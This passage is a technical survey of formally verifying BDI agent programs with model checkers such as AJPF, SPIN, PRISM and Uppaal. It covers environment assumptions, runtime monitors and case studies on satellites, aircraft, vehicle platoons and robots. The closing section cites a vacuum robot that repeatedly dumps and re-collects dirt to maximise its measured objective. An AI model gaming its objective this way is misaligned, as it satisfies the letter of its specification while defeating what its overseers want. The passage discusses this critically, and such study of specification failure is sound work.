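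Property-based slicing reduces the search by removing parts of the program that cannot affect the property. In outline, a slicing algorithm starts with the beliefs, goals and actions that the property mentions. It keeps every plan that can change them, then every plan that can affect the triggers or guards of those plans, and so on until there are no more to keep. For a property about obstacles, it might discard a plan that only records the temperature. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues report that slicing significantly reduced the state space of AgentSpeak programs without affecting whether the chosen property held. But each property may need a different slice. Dennis and colleagues had not yet added slicing to AJPF when they published their two-stage work.

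Reusing an exported model also saves time. AJPF normally reruns the whole program for each property, although the program's states do not depend on the property. In the two-stage method, AJPF runs the program once and records a graph in which each state is only a number and a list of the basic statements, such as `B obstacle`, that are true in it. SPIN can then check any LTL formula built from those statements without rerunning the program. For the satellite leader, AJPF took 80 minutes in total to check five formulas separately. Exporting a graph with all the necessary statements took 22 minutes, and SPIN then took at most 24 seconds per formula.

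Dennis and colleagues found no saving when they had only one formula to check. An export also has to cover the whole program, whereas a search for `◇found` can stop exploring each branch as soon as `found` becomes true. In a certified project, SPIN would be one more tool for the certifying authority to assess.

### Other ways to check an agent program

Several other methods do not use JPF. They differ in what they examine and what their users must trust. All of them also depend on some description of the agent's surroundings.

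| Method | What it examines | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The program, running in an interpreter | The toolkit, JPF and AJPF's LTL algorithm; also the interpreter, if the agent will run in a different one |
| Translation of AgentSpeak(F) for SPIN | A model of the program and its interpreter | The translator and SPIN |
| Interpreter-based checker for GOAL | States that a GOAL interpreter generates | The interpreter and a checker built for it |
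| Translation of vGOAL | A state graph that the vGOAL interpreter helps to generate | The interpreter, the translator and a standard model checker |
| Bigraph encoding of CAN | Every run that the language's rules allow | The encoding, the tool that explores it and a standard model checker |
| Theorem proving for GOAL | A mathematical definition of the language and the program | The definition and the proof assistant |

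The translation for SPIN, which came before AJPF, takes programs written in AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak whose programs always have finitely many states. The user has to set limits in advance, including the maximum numbers of beliefs, waiting events and unread messages. If the agent needs more plans in progress than the limit allows, the verification stops with an error. The translator turns each plan into a procedure in Promela, SPIN's input language, and adds a model of the reasoning cycle. Dennis and colleagues later criticised translations like this one as hard to understand and error-prone, because each new agent language needs its own.

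The advantage is speed. In one example, a robot searches a grid of 25 squares for two randomly placed pieces of garbage and takes them to a second robot, which burns them. Three tools checked whether, at some point, the first robot both intends to continue its search and believes it is searching.

| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| JPF, on a translation into Java | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
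| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF visited far fewer states than SPIN, but it took about 1.4 seconds per state, compared with about 0.2 milliseconds for SPIN. Dennis and colleagues warn that the two Java results are hard to compare because JPF had changed between them, but the difference from SPIN is too large for that change to explain. Much of the checking time comes from placing the garbage at random. With the garbage in fixed positions, JPF needed 77 seconds and SPIN needed five.

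The same example produced a counterexample that exposed a mistake in the specification. Bordini and colleagues had required that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage at its position, there will eventually be garbage at the second robot's position. This requirement fails at the end of the job, although it had seemed right to them. The first robot delivers the last piece, and the second burns it before the first has updated its beliefs. For a moment the first robot still believes there is garbage at its position, but none is left and no more will arrive.

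A checker can also generate states by using an agent language's interpreter directly. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, describe an earlier checker for GOAL that does this. It was faster than AJPF on a simple block-stacking problem, but its developers validated it only on single agents, and it lacks techniques for reducing the number of states.

Yang and Holvoet's own method uses vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for specifying decisions. Their translator uses the vGOAL interpreter to find the possible next states, builds a complete state graph and passes it to NuSMV, or to Storm if the model includes probabilities. They proved that the graph behaves as the language's definition prescribes. The proof assumes that the interpreter implements the definition correctly, so users must still trust the interpreter.

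Yang and Holvoet tested the method on three robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse. With one delivery per robot, the graph had 1,799 states, and the translator built it in 90 seconds. With three deliveries each, the graph had 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to build. NuSMV checked the larger graph in 24 minutes, so here too, generating the states took most of the time. To find mistakes sooner, they first check each robot alone without repeated deliveries, and then all the robots together with one delivery each. An error in one of these smaller models shows that the full specification is faulty, but the full specification may still be faulty if the smaller models have no errors.

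In *CAN-verify*, Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues check programs against the rules of the language instead of one interpreter. They encode programs in the BDI language CAN as bigraphs, graphs that show which things contain others and which are linked. Rewriting rules represent the steps of the reasoning cycle. One tool explores every sequence of rewrites, and PRISM checks the result. In one example, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The check showed that the mission does not always succeed, probably because the two tasks compete for memory and storage. When the drone did one task after the other, the mission always succeeded.

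In AJPF, Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan, but this method follows CAN's rules, which allow any applicable plan. An equivalent of the obstacle robot would therefore fail in CAN even with the stopping plan listed first, because it could still choose the other one. This makes the test stricter, which is useful for a program that may later run in a different interpreter. The method is still subject to state explosion. For a robot that patrols a building, the time to build the model rose exponentially with the number of floors, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours.

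Newer tools apply similar ideas to other kinds of agent. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs, which describe the order in which an agent system carries out its steps. It extracts a model from the developer's framework with a single function call, whereas an equivalent SPIN model of a small email-sorting workflow took about 60 lines of handwritten Promela. In *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) avoid state explosion by not searching every run. Their tool checks whether each step in a finite sequence of states and actions follows a set of rules. It always finishes, but its result covers only the sequences it is given.

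Theorem proving covers every run without visiting the states individually. To prove a safety property, one typically shows that it holds at the start and that no step of the program can make it false. Such a proof for the rescue robot could cover grids of every size at once, while AJPF needs a new search for each size. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced GOAL together with a proof theory in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, and proved an example program correct. More recently, Jensen has applied Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof by computer, to BDI programs. This approach requires trusting little software, but someone still has to check that the mathematical definition matches the interpreter that runs the agent.

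In 2011, Dennis and colleagues chose model checking because theorem proving was usually only partly automatic and needed experts. A failed proof attempt may also mean either that the program is wrong or that the person has not found the right argument, whereas a failed check gives a counterexample that shows what went wrong.

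## The model of the environment and the assumptions it carries

A model checker runs the agent program but not the world around it, so an environment model has to supply the percepts that would normally come from sensors. The rescue robot can believe that it sees a human only if its sensors report one. Without simulated percepts, Dennis and colleagues could have checked only the runs in which it never sees anybody. Each choice in the environment model is an assumption about what can reach the agent.

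### Every combination of percepts

Dennis and colleagues make as few of these choices as they can. In their satellites, a separate program called the abstraction engine turns sensor data into beliefs. These beliefs are all the agent receives from the sensors, so engineers can list its possible percepts by reading the engine's code.

For one satellite, the list had four kinds of entry: the satellite is close to a certain position, a certain thruster is broken, a thruster is using a certain fuel line, and a plan for reaching a position is ready. The last kind includes the plan's name, which the control software generates as it runs. The agent passes this name on without examining it, so a single placeholder could represent every possible name.

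Each time the agent acts, the environment model picks a random set of percepts from the list. JPF explores every possible pick, as it does for other random choices. After a command to move, some sets include the percept that the satellite has arrived and others do not, so the search covers both successful and failed actions. The model picks messages in the same way, but the engineers list the possible messages by reading the other agents' code.

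This model is an over-approximation because it allows every pattern of the listed percepts, including patterns that never occur in reality. It is safe to use in proofs as long as its runs include all the real ones. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore call the method agnostic about how the world behaves.

The guarantee still depends on which percepts and messages are listed and on the timing. Dennis and colleagues chose the percepts by hand, and they wanted to automate this step so that nobody could overlook a percept. Their list of messages also leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown or malicious agents.

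The environment model is based on the assumption that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. In reality, an obstacle might appear after a robot has chosen its plan for following a path but before it sends the command to the wheels. The model contains no run in which this happens, so a proof based on the model does not cover it.

### What the coarse model costs

The search grows quickly because each extra yes-or-no percept doubles the number of possible combinations. Checking one satellite property with two possible percepts covered 33 states and took ten seconds. Checking a similar property with eight possible percepts, including faults in three thrusters, covered 16,609 states and took 79 minutes.

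Some of the extra runs are impossible, or seem so. In a cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues let the agent perceive that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. If a program fails only on such a run, the counterexample may be a false alarm, and an engineer has to decide whether to ignore it. The decision can be hard because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor could report both actions, and a driver could press both pedals.

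Liveness properties cause false alarms of another kind, because the model allows a percept never to arrive. A satellite that requests a plan may wait for it forever, so the property that it eventually takes up its position fails. Dennis and colleagues deal with this by adding assumptions to the formula. One of them says that whenever the agent requests a plan for the middle position, it eventually believes it has one:

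`□(A query(get_close_to(middle)) → ◇B have_plan(middle))`

In the full property, the assumptions are explicit conditions: if this assumption holds and the plan is carried out successfully, then the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position.

But longer formulas need larger automata. When Dennis and colleagues allowed for thruster faults, they could include assumptions about repairs to the x thruster, but adding the same assumptions for y and z made the automaton too large, so they removed faults in y and z from the list of percepts. The result therefore assumes that those two thrusters never break. This assumption is not in the formula, although the published table of inputs shows it.

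### From beliefs to a rescue

Explicit assumptions can also turn a result about beliefs into one about the world. For the rescue robot, the model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe, for each square, that it is in that square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues needed three premises that the model checker did not prove.

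| Premise | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sensors | The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square | `□(B human ↔ same_square)` |
| Correct movement | For every square, the robot believes it is there exactly when it is there | `□(B at(x,y) ↔ robot_at(x,y))` |
| A stationary human | There is a square that the human never leaves | `□human_at(x,y)` for some square |

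The conclusion is `◇(B human ∧ same_square)`, and there are two cases to consider.

Suppose the robot believes at some point that it sees a human. Since its sensors are correct, the two are in the same square at that moment, and the conclusion holds.

In the second case, the robot never believes it sees a human. Model checking showed that it eventually believes it is in each square, including the one where the human is. Since its movement is correct, it is in the human's square when it believes it is. The human has not left, so correct sensors make the robot believe it sees a human. This is a contradiction, so the second case cannot occur. The Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, proved the result automatically for the three-by-three grid.

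The argument fails if the person can move. The robot could check the top row, find nobody and move on to the middle row, and the person could then crawl from the bottom row to the top. The robot would visit every remaining square, conclude that the area is empty and leave, even though its sensors and motors work perfectly.

The premise that the human stays still is easy to forget. Fisher, Dennis and Webster omit it when they summarise the same example, saying that, with accurate sensors and correct motor control, either the robot will find the human or the area is actually empty. The crawling person is a counterexample to that summary.

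The movement premise has a problem too. Because the robot records each new position before it moves there, the premise is, strictly speaking, false for this program. A weaker one is enough for the proof:

`□(B at(x,y) → ◇robot_at(x,y))`

Under this assumption, whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it is already there or gets there later. This allows for a delay in reaching the square but rules out a wheel that jams permanently.

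### Checking two robots separately

A similar deduction can join results about several agents. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers check each agent alone, under stated assumptions about what it receives from the others, and then show that those assumptions hold. In the rescue example, the searching robot s has to tell the lifting robot l where the human is. The argument has three steps:

- The searcher's program guarantees that if it believes it has found a human, it eventually believes it has sent a message: `□(B_s found → ◇B_s sent)`.
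- The radio link is assumed to deliver every message eventually: `□(B_s sent → ◇B_l received)`.
- The lifter's program guarantees that if it receives such a message, it eventually believes the human is free: `□(B_l received → ◇B_l free)`.

Together they imply `□(B_s found → ◇B_l free)`, meaning that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free. Dennis and colleagues checked the two programs separately, with random percepts and messages, so neither check relied on the other robot behaving well. Checking them separately also avoids the state explosion that comes from combining the two robots' states.

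This lifter concludes that the human is free simply because it has moved some rubble. The guarantee for the version that waits until its sensors report a clear area also assumes that they eventually will. Other branches of engineering can support some of these assumptions. For example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest that a separate proof about a satellite's path-planning algorithm could show that the command to return to the path eventually brings the satellite back to it.

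### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Adding assumptions to the environment model makes the search smaller, but the proof then does not cover runs that break those assumptions. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) propose using one description of the environment both to build the model for the proof and to check the assumptions while the system is operating. Engineers write the description in a small language with three kinds of constraint.

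| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When | One percept can be present only while another is present, or only while it is absent | The driver accelerates only when it is safe |
| Before | One percept can appear only after another percept or an action | The rover's wheels are ready before it completes a movement |
| Cause | An action produces a percept | The command to open the mast makes the rover perceive an open mast |

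A compiler turns the constraints into a trace expression, which defines the permitted sequences of percepts and actions. Software uses this expression to generate an environment model for AJPF that leaves out the forbidden combinations. It also generates a monitor, which follows events in the running system and reports any that the trace expression does not permit.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control agent in a motorway simulation and on a simulated Curiosity rover that patrols four points on Mars.

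| | Cruise control | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Possible percepts | 4 | 8 |
| Check without constraints | 7,378 states, 12 minutes 7 seconds | Ran out of memory |
| Check with constraints | 2,947 states, 4 minutes 33 seconds | 10,438 states, 51 seconds |
| Violation that the monitor caught | The driver accelerated when it was unsafe | The mast failed to open |
| Average monitoring time per event | About 0.5 milliseconds | About 0.68 milliseconds |

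The cruise-control property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe again that it is safe or that it is braking. The first version of the agent satisfied this with or without constraints, but it did not let the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program to let the driver override it. Without constraints, the property failed, because a driver who kept accelerating could keep the car from ever braking. The property held under the constraint that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

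In the simulator, the driver could accelerate in unsafe conditions and crash the verified car. The monitor reported the violation when the unsafe acceleration occurred. The violation means that the proof no longer applies, but reporting it does not stop the car. Ferrando and colleagues suggest using the monitor during testing to correct the assumptions, or pairing it with a failsafe system after deployment.

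The other cruise-control constraint is doubtful. It requires the driver to have accelerated before the car can perceive that it is at the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, but this agent can accelerate by itself, and reaching the limit is its initial goal. If it did so before the driver had accelerated, it would be working as intended on a run that the proof did not cover. Part of the reduction in states may therefore come from leaving out ordinary driving. The monitor would at least report the first such run.

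The rover could not have been checked without the constraints. The property was that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling point a with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling point b with the mast closed and the arm open. One of the constraints is the assumption that the command to open the mast always works. Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail in the simulation, so the rover never perceived an open mast. The monitor reported the violation at the rover's next action, a command to turn right.

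The delay arises because a missing percept might only be late, so the monitor has to wait for some other event that the constraint forbids. A monitor could never refute the assumption that the radio eventually delivers every message, or that a satellite eventually receives its plan, because the message or plan might still arrive. An engineer could set a deadline, such as ten seconds, which a monitor with a clock could check, but a deadline is a stronger assumption than eventual delivery.

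The monitor also receives only the agent's actions and the percepts that the abstraction engine reports. If a camera misses a wall, the report "no obstacle" may fit every constraint. The monitor can catch percepts that contradict each other or the expected effects of an action, but it cannot generally check whether they are true. Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the environment models they generate behave as the trace expressions specify.

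### Unreliable sensors

BDI agents are vulnerable to bad sensor readings because, as *Probabilistic Selection in AgentSpeak(L)* (2014) points out, their reasoning treats false percepts as true facts. The over-approximate model covers some misreadings, since it allows percepts to appear or be missing at random, but it doesn't show how often they lead to failure. The deduction about the rescue robot assumes that every reading is right.

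Even fairly reliable sensors can often violate that assumption over a whole run. Suppose the robot takes one reading in each of 36 squares, and each reading is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. All 36 readings are right with probability 0.98³⁶, or about 48%, so the premise of correct sensors fails on more than half the runs. The robot can still succeed on some of those runs, because errors after it has found the person do not matter. If the person is equally likely to be in any square, and a false alarm ends the search, the robot finds the person about 70% of the time.

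Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove results of this kind. In their example theorem, if sensor readings and actions are each 98% reliable, there is a 97% chance that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. Exporting the program to PRISM, as in the drone example, makes such calculations possible. For single GOAL agents, Yang and Holvoet describe a similar method that uses a translator with PRISM or Storm.

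The model's probabilities are also assumptions, and so is the independence of the events they describe. Suppose a sensor misses a buried person one time in ten, and the robot searches the whole area twice. If the misses are independent, the robot overlooks the person on both searches 1% of the time. But if the sensor misses people because they are too deep in the rubble, the second search fails whenever the first does, and the figure stays at 10%.

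*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes using the probabilistic model during operation as well. Engineers would describe the agent's environment in ordinary language, and software would translate the description for PRISM. The agent could then query the model to compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing one. This could improve its decisions, but it would also make them depend on the environment model. If the model underestimated how often a sensor fails, the agent might choose an option that is too risky, and a check against the same model would underestimate the risk too.

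## Results for satellites, aircraft, vehicles and robots

Researchers have used these methods on small agent programs for satellites, cars, aircraft and robots. Dennis or Fisher took part in nearly all the studies, so the results come largely from one research community. The specifications come from more varied sources.

| System | What the agent decides | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
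| Satellites in formation | How to reach and hold a position, and how to respond to faults | The researchers' own account of the task |
| Cruise control | When to accelerate and brake | A mathematical proof about moving cars |
| Unmanned aircraft | When to taxi, take off, turn and avoid other aircraft | The UK's Rules of the Air, and interviews with experts |
| Vehicle platoon | When to join or leave, and when to switch to automatic control | Platooning procedures from the engineering literature |
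| Car at a junction | When to proceed | The UK's Highway Code |
| Taxi on a grid | What to hit if a crash is unavoidable | The researchers' invention |
| Agent with an ethical policy | Which plan to choose when none is harmless | A ranking of principles |
| Nuclear inspection robot | When to make an emergency stop | A hazard analysis |

### Satellites

Dennis and colleagues' satellite agents had already run in simulation and on hardware before anyone model-checked them. No regulator has written rules for such an agent, so the researchers had to decide themselves what it should do.

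An obvious requirement is that the satellite always believes it is on its path, or `□B on_path`. But a broken fuel line can vent and knock the satellite off course, which no agent program can prevent. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore describe properties about the agent's response:

- If the satellite notices that it has left its path, it eventually intends to return: `□(B ¬on_path → ◇I on_path)`.
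- The satellite eventually believes that it is on its path and never stops believing it: `◇□B on_path`. This result assumes that the control software can bring the satellite to the path and hold it there.
- If a thruster may have a fault that the agent cannot fix, the satellite eventually either believes permanently that it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem: `◇(□B on_path ∨ B informed(ground, problem))`.

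A satellite that reported a problem immediately and never moved would satisfy the third property, so it is useful only alongside the others.

Some proofs failed at first and exposed mistakes in the program. If the satellite received a message to change position while it was returning to its path, it could try to move to two places at once. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention several bugs of this kind. Checking also led Dennis and colleagues to add plans for cases they had not covered, such as a thruster reported broken after an abort.

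These mistakes depend on the order of events. To find one on hardware, a tester has to make a fault or message arrive at the wrong moment, whereas the environment model can deliver any listed percept whenever the agent acts. Some of these sequences may never happen in orbit, but adding a plan to handle them takes little work.

### Cruise control

Dennis and colleagues took the specification for their cruise-control agent from an existing proof. Other researchers had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following one another do not collide if each obeys certain constraints on accelerating and braking. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check that their agent obeys these constraints.

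KeYmaera can cover every speed and distance, which AJPF cannot, but its proof is about a mathematical model of a car, while AJPF checks the program that makes the decisions. The two proofs are linked by the agent's belief that it is safe to accelerate, which other software has to work out correctly from speeds and distances.

This specification has an advantage over the researchers' own list of requirements for the satellites because there is a proof that obeying it prevents collisions, at least in the model. Its value therefore does not depend only on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

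### Aircraft and the Rules of the Air

A manufacturer seeking approval for a conventional aircraft does not have to certify the pilot, because regulators assume that a qualified crew will fly it. If software makes the pilot's decisions, somebody has to show that it makes them properly. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, used the UK's Rules of the Air as a written standard for those decisions. The rules run to around 15,000 words, and some involve ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. Webster and colleagues started with three clear ones:

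1. If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They first wrote a simple model of the aircraft's decisions in Promela. It satisfied all three rules, and SPIN checked each one in milliseconds. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which also satisfied the rules, but AJPF took minutes or hours.

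The first two rules can conflict when another aircraft approaches during a turn near an aerodrome. In the Promela version, the formula for the second rule applies only if nothing is approaching. The formulas for the Gwendolen agent have no such exception:

`□(B approaching → B direction(right))`

`□((B change_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction(right))`

If all the conditions held at once, the agent would have to both believe and not believe that its direction was to the right. Since the agent satisfies both formulas, its beliefs never meet all the conditions at once, presumably because it stops believing that it is changing heading when it starts to avoid the other aircraft. The exception is now in how the program updates its beliefs, so a regulator who read only the formulas would not see it.

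Webster and colleagues tested the method by planting an error. They changed a plan so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation, and the aircraft would start to turn right and then turn left. AJPF found the error when it checked the first rule. The error resembles that of the robot that sees both an obstacle and a path. Because the researchers knew about it in advance, the test does not show that checking finds unsuspected errors.

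They also allowed the agent to break the first rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The new agent turns left in that case, as Webster and colleagues argue a competent pilot would. This agent would have failed the original property, so they replaced that property with three, for an aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right, and one whose intention is unknown. Their reading of the rules is sensible, but the specification now reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the official text.

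Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) went much further in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checking 23 properties of an agent that takes a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. The agent polls its seven subsystems in turn, which stops them from overwhelming it with information and keeps the model checker's search smaller. Some properties come from the Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the conduct expected of a competent pilot whether or not a rule requires it. For example, a pilot must pay attention to air traffic control, which becomes `□◇B polled(atc)`, meaning that the agent never permanently stops polling the air traffic control subsystem.

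Translating the rules into formulas involved many decisions. Three different rules about avoiding other aircraft became the same formula:

`□(B intruder → ◇B flight_phase(emergency_avoid))`

One of these is the rule about turning right, although the formula does not mention a direction. Webster and colleagues justify this omission by noting that a separate route planner chooses the avoidance route and will steer right. Another rule requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, and they argue that entering the avoidance phase is the only measure this agent has. Both arguments depend on the rest of the aircraft, so a new planner could make the formula a poor translation even if the agent stayed the same.

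The formula for the weather rule is stricter than the rule itself. Under the rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not set off for certain aerodromes if forecasts show poor visibility or low cloud on arrival. The formula requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever once these conditions hold. An agent that waited for the fog to clear and then left would obey the rule but violate the formula.

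The rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures posed a different problem, because the agent's beliefs did not include exact distances. The first formula required the agent to enter its avoidance phase at some point after a sensor warning, but set no deadline. Webster and colleagues therefore built a second environment model that represented physical distances, and proved that in this model the aircraft would always stay at least 500 feet from an intruder.

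This study also found an error that nobody had planted, when one version of the agent failed one of the 23 properties. Webster and colleagues traced the cause, corrected the program and checked it again, which they present as part of a cycle of design, programming and verification. The example shows that checking is useful during development, but not necessarily that simulation would have missed the error.

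### Platoons of vehicles

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) wrote an agent that handles joining and leaving. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission, and the leader tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. The driver of the joining vehicle then changes lane by hand. The agent switches on automatic speed control, then switches on automatic steering once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front.

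Kamali and colleagues based five safety requirements on these procedures. One is that a vehicle must not start to change lane before the leader agrees. Its formula uses the "weak until" operator W, where `φ W ψ` means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. With simplified names, it is:

`□(G join → (¬A change_lane W B agreement))`

For most of the other requirements they print a shorter formula that covers only a special case. For automatic steering, it is:

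`□(G join ∧ ¬B close_enough) → □¬A automatic_steering`

The formula applies only to runs on which the vehicle never believes it is close enough. A vehicle that switches on automatic steering at 60 metres and later closes to 15 metres has broken the requirement. But because it eventually believes it is close enough, the condition before the arrow is false and the run satisfies the formula. Kamali and colleagues say that they chose the special cases for brevity and that the W form would also work. Anyone relying on the result would need to know that the stronger formula had passed too.

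The agent checks took around 12 hours, even though each covered only one vehicle with simulated messages from the others. AJPF also cannot handle exact times, so Kamali and colleagues built a second model by hand for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. This model covered a leader and three following vehicles but left out the agents' internal reasoning, and Uppaal checked its properties in less than three seconds. To connect the Uppaal model to the agent code, they wrote temporal formulas that described the model's behaviour without its timing, and verified them on the code.

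They also proved that results from the two tools can be combined. The proof requires that no property mixes the two concerns, for example by setting a deadline for forming a belief. It also assumes that the agent's reasoning takes no significant time.

Uppaal proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds in the hand-built model, but the engineers' printed estimates for the steps add up to between 30 and 70 seconds. They estimated 15 to 25 seconds for changing lane, and 5 to 15 seconds each for making space, closing up and restoring the normal gap. The model may include other delays or use different durations.

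The slow search also limited what the verified agent could do. Kamali and colleagues wanted the agent to keep the platoon safe during recoverable communication delays and to dissolve the platoon if the delays were too serious. When they added procedures for these two tasks, AJPF could no longer verify any property. They therefore left both procedures out of the verified program, even though they matter most when something goes wrong.

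A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), reused the agent with minor changes and did not verify the earlier properties again. This saves many hours, but the old results carry over only if the changes cannot affect them.

### Junctions, crashes and ethical rankings

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle Modelled as an Agent*, used the UK's Highway Code much as the aircraft studies used the Rules of the Air. They wrote its junction rules in temporal logic and built them into an agent. The Code is written for people, and it tells drivers to wait for a gap large enough to join a road safely. An agent can have a belief that such a gap exists, but somebody still has to decide how large the gap must be.

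*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that drives a taxi carrying passengers around a square grid. The grid has fixed obstacles, each of which would cause low, moderate or high damage in a crash. Fernandes and colleagues had no official rule for what the taxi should do when it could not avoid a crash. If obstacles block every way out, their agent must choose one that causes low damage, or moderate damage if there is no better option. They verified this property with AJPF, and they say they aimed to verify the plans, not to evaluate a real vehicle.

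The ranking covers only damage to the taxi. If the obstacles included people, the agent could satisfy its specification by choosing to hit a pedestrian rather than a wall, because the wall would damage the car more.

Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, gave their agent an explicit policy that ranks ethical principles by importance. When every available plan would violate some principle, the agent should choose the plan whose violations are least serious under the policy. They verified that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. "Most ethical" means ranked highest by the policy, so a bad policy would lead the verified agent to make bad choices. But people can examine and dispute the ranking without reading the agent's plans, because it is written down separately.

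### A robot that has to stop

In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis started from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and derive requirements from that list. Their wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, and a separate BDI agent can override it. The agent has one plan: when it believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped.

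The hazard analysis required the robot to keep a safe distance from obstacles. The researchers made this more precise by requiring it to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They then used FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic, and adapted the result for AJPF:

`□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)`

The formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF cannot express explicit times. A robot that stopped a minute after detecting a wall would satisfy it. The plan also records `stopped` without waiting for evidence from the wheels, so the agent would believe it had stopped even if the motors did not respond to the command.

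The environment model code printed in *Safe-ROS* randomly supplies the percept `stopped` but never `too_close`. Unless another part of the model supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes it is too close during the search, and the property would hold even if the agent had no plan.

The researchers also verified the component that gives the agent priority over the navigation software. They modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it sends a speed of zero after a request to stop and otherwise passes on the navigation commands unchanged. The component on the robot is written in Python, so the proof applies to it only if the Python code matches the Dafny model, which is assumed.

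Physical tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the agent had to intervene so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from unsafe areas. They also note that a robot that stops beside a hazard may not be safe. The verified property does not address this, because stopping is enough to satisfy it.

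### Errors that testing had missed

The satellite study gives the clearest evidence that model checking can find errors that testing missed, since the code had already run in simulation and on hardware. The 2014 aircraft study found a real error during development, and the 2011 study found one the researchers had planted. Kamali and colleagues tried their platoon agent in a driving simulator and on small outdoor vehicles, and report no program errors from model checking.

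More simulation might have found some of these errors too. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field tests. The researchers could reproduce all but one in a simple simulation, so a crude model of the world is often enough to trigger a bug. But they already knew which bugs to look for, whereas a satellite tester who does not suspect a problem with a message that arrives during a return to the path has no particular reason to simulate such a message.

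A fairer comparison would give random simulation and model checking the same agent, environment model and computing time, and count the errors each finds. Simulation might do well on a large program like the full platoon agent, which AJPF could not finish checking, because even an incomplete set of simulated runs can reveal an error. Detecting the error would still require a property to check the runs against, or a person watching them.

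## What a proof shows if the specification may be wrong

A robot that stops a minute too late, or a taxi that hits a pedestrian to avoid a wall, could satisfy the formulas that researchers verified for such agents, and the proofs would still be correct. Anyone who relies on these proofs also assumes that the specification expresses what people want, and no proof of this kind supports that assumption.

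### The form of the guarantee

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a verification theorem about an agent as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For an agent checked with AJPF, φ is the environment model and any assumptions written into the formula, and ψ is the rest of the formula. There are two ways the agent can still act badly when the theorem is true.

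One possibility is that φ is false in the real world and the behaviour violates ψ. This happens to the rescue robot when the buried person crawls from one square to another.

The other possibility is that the behaviour satisfies ψ and people still find it highly undesirable. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its dirt container. The robot will dump its dirt and clean it up again, over and over. If the room contains 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once collects 100 grams, while a robot that then dumps and collects the same dirt nine more times collects 1,000 grams and leaves the floor no cleaner. A proof that the robot collects as much as possible would prove that it behaves like this. Russell and colleagues point out that the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

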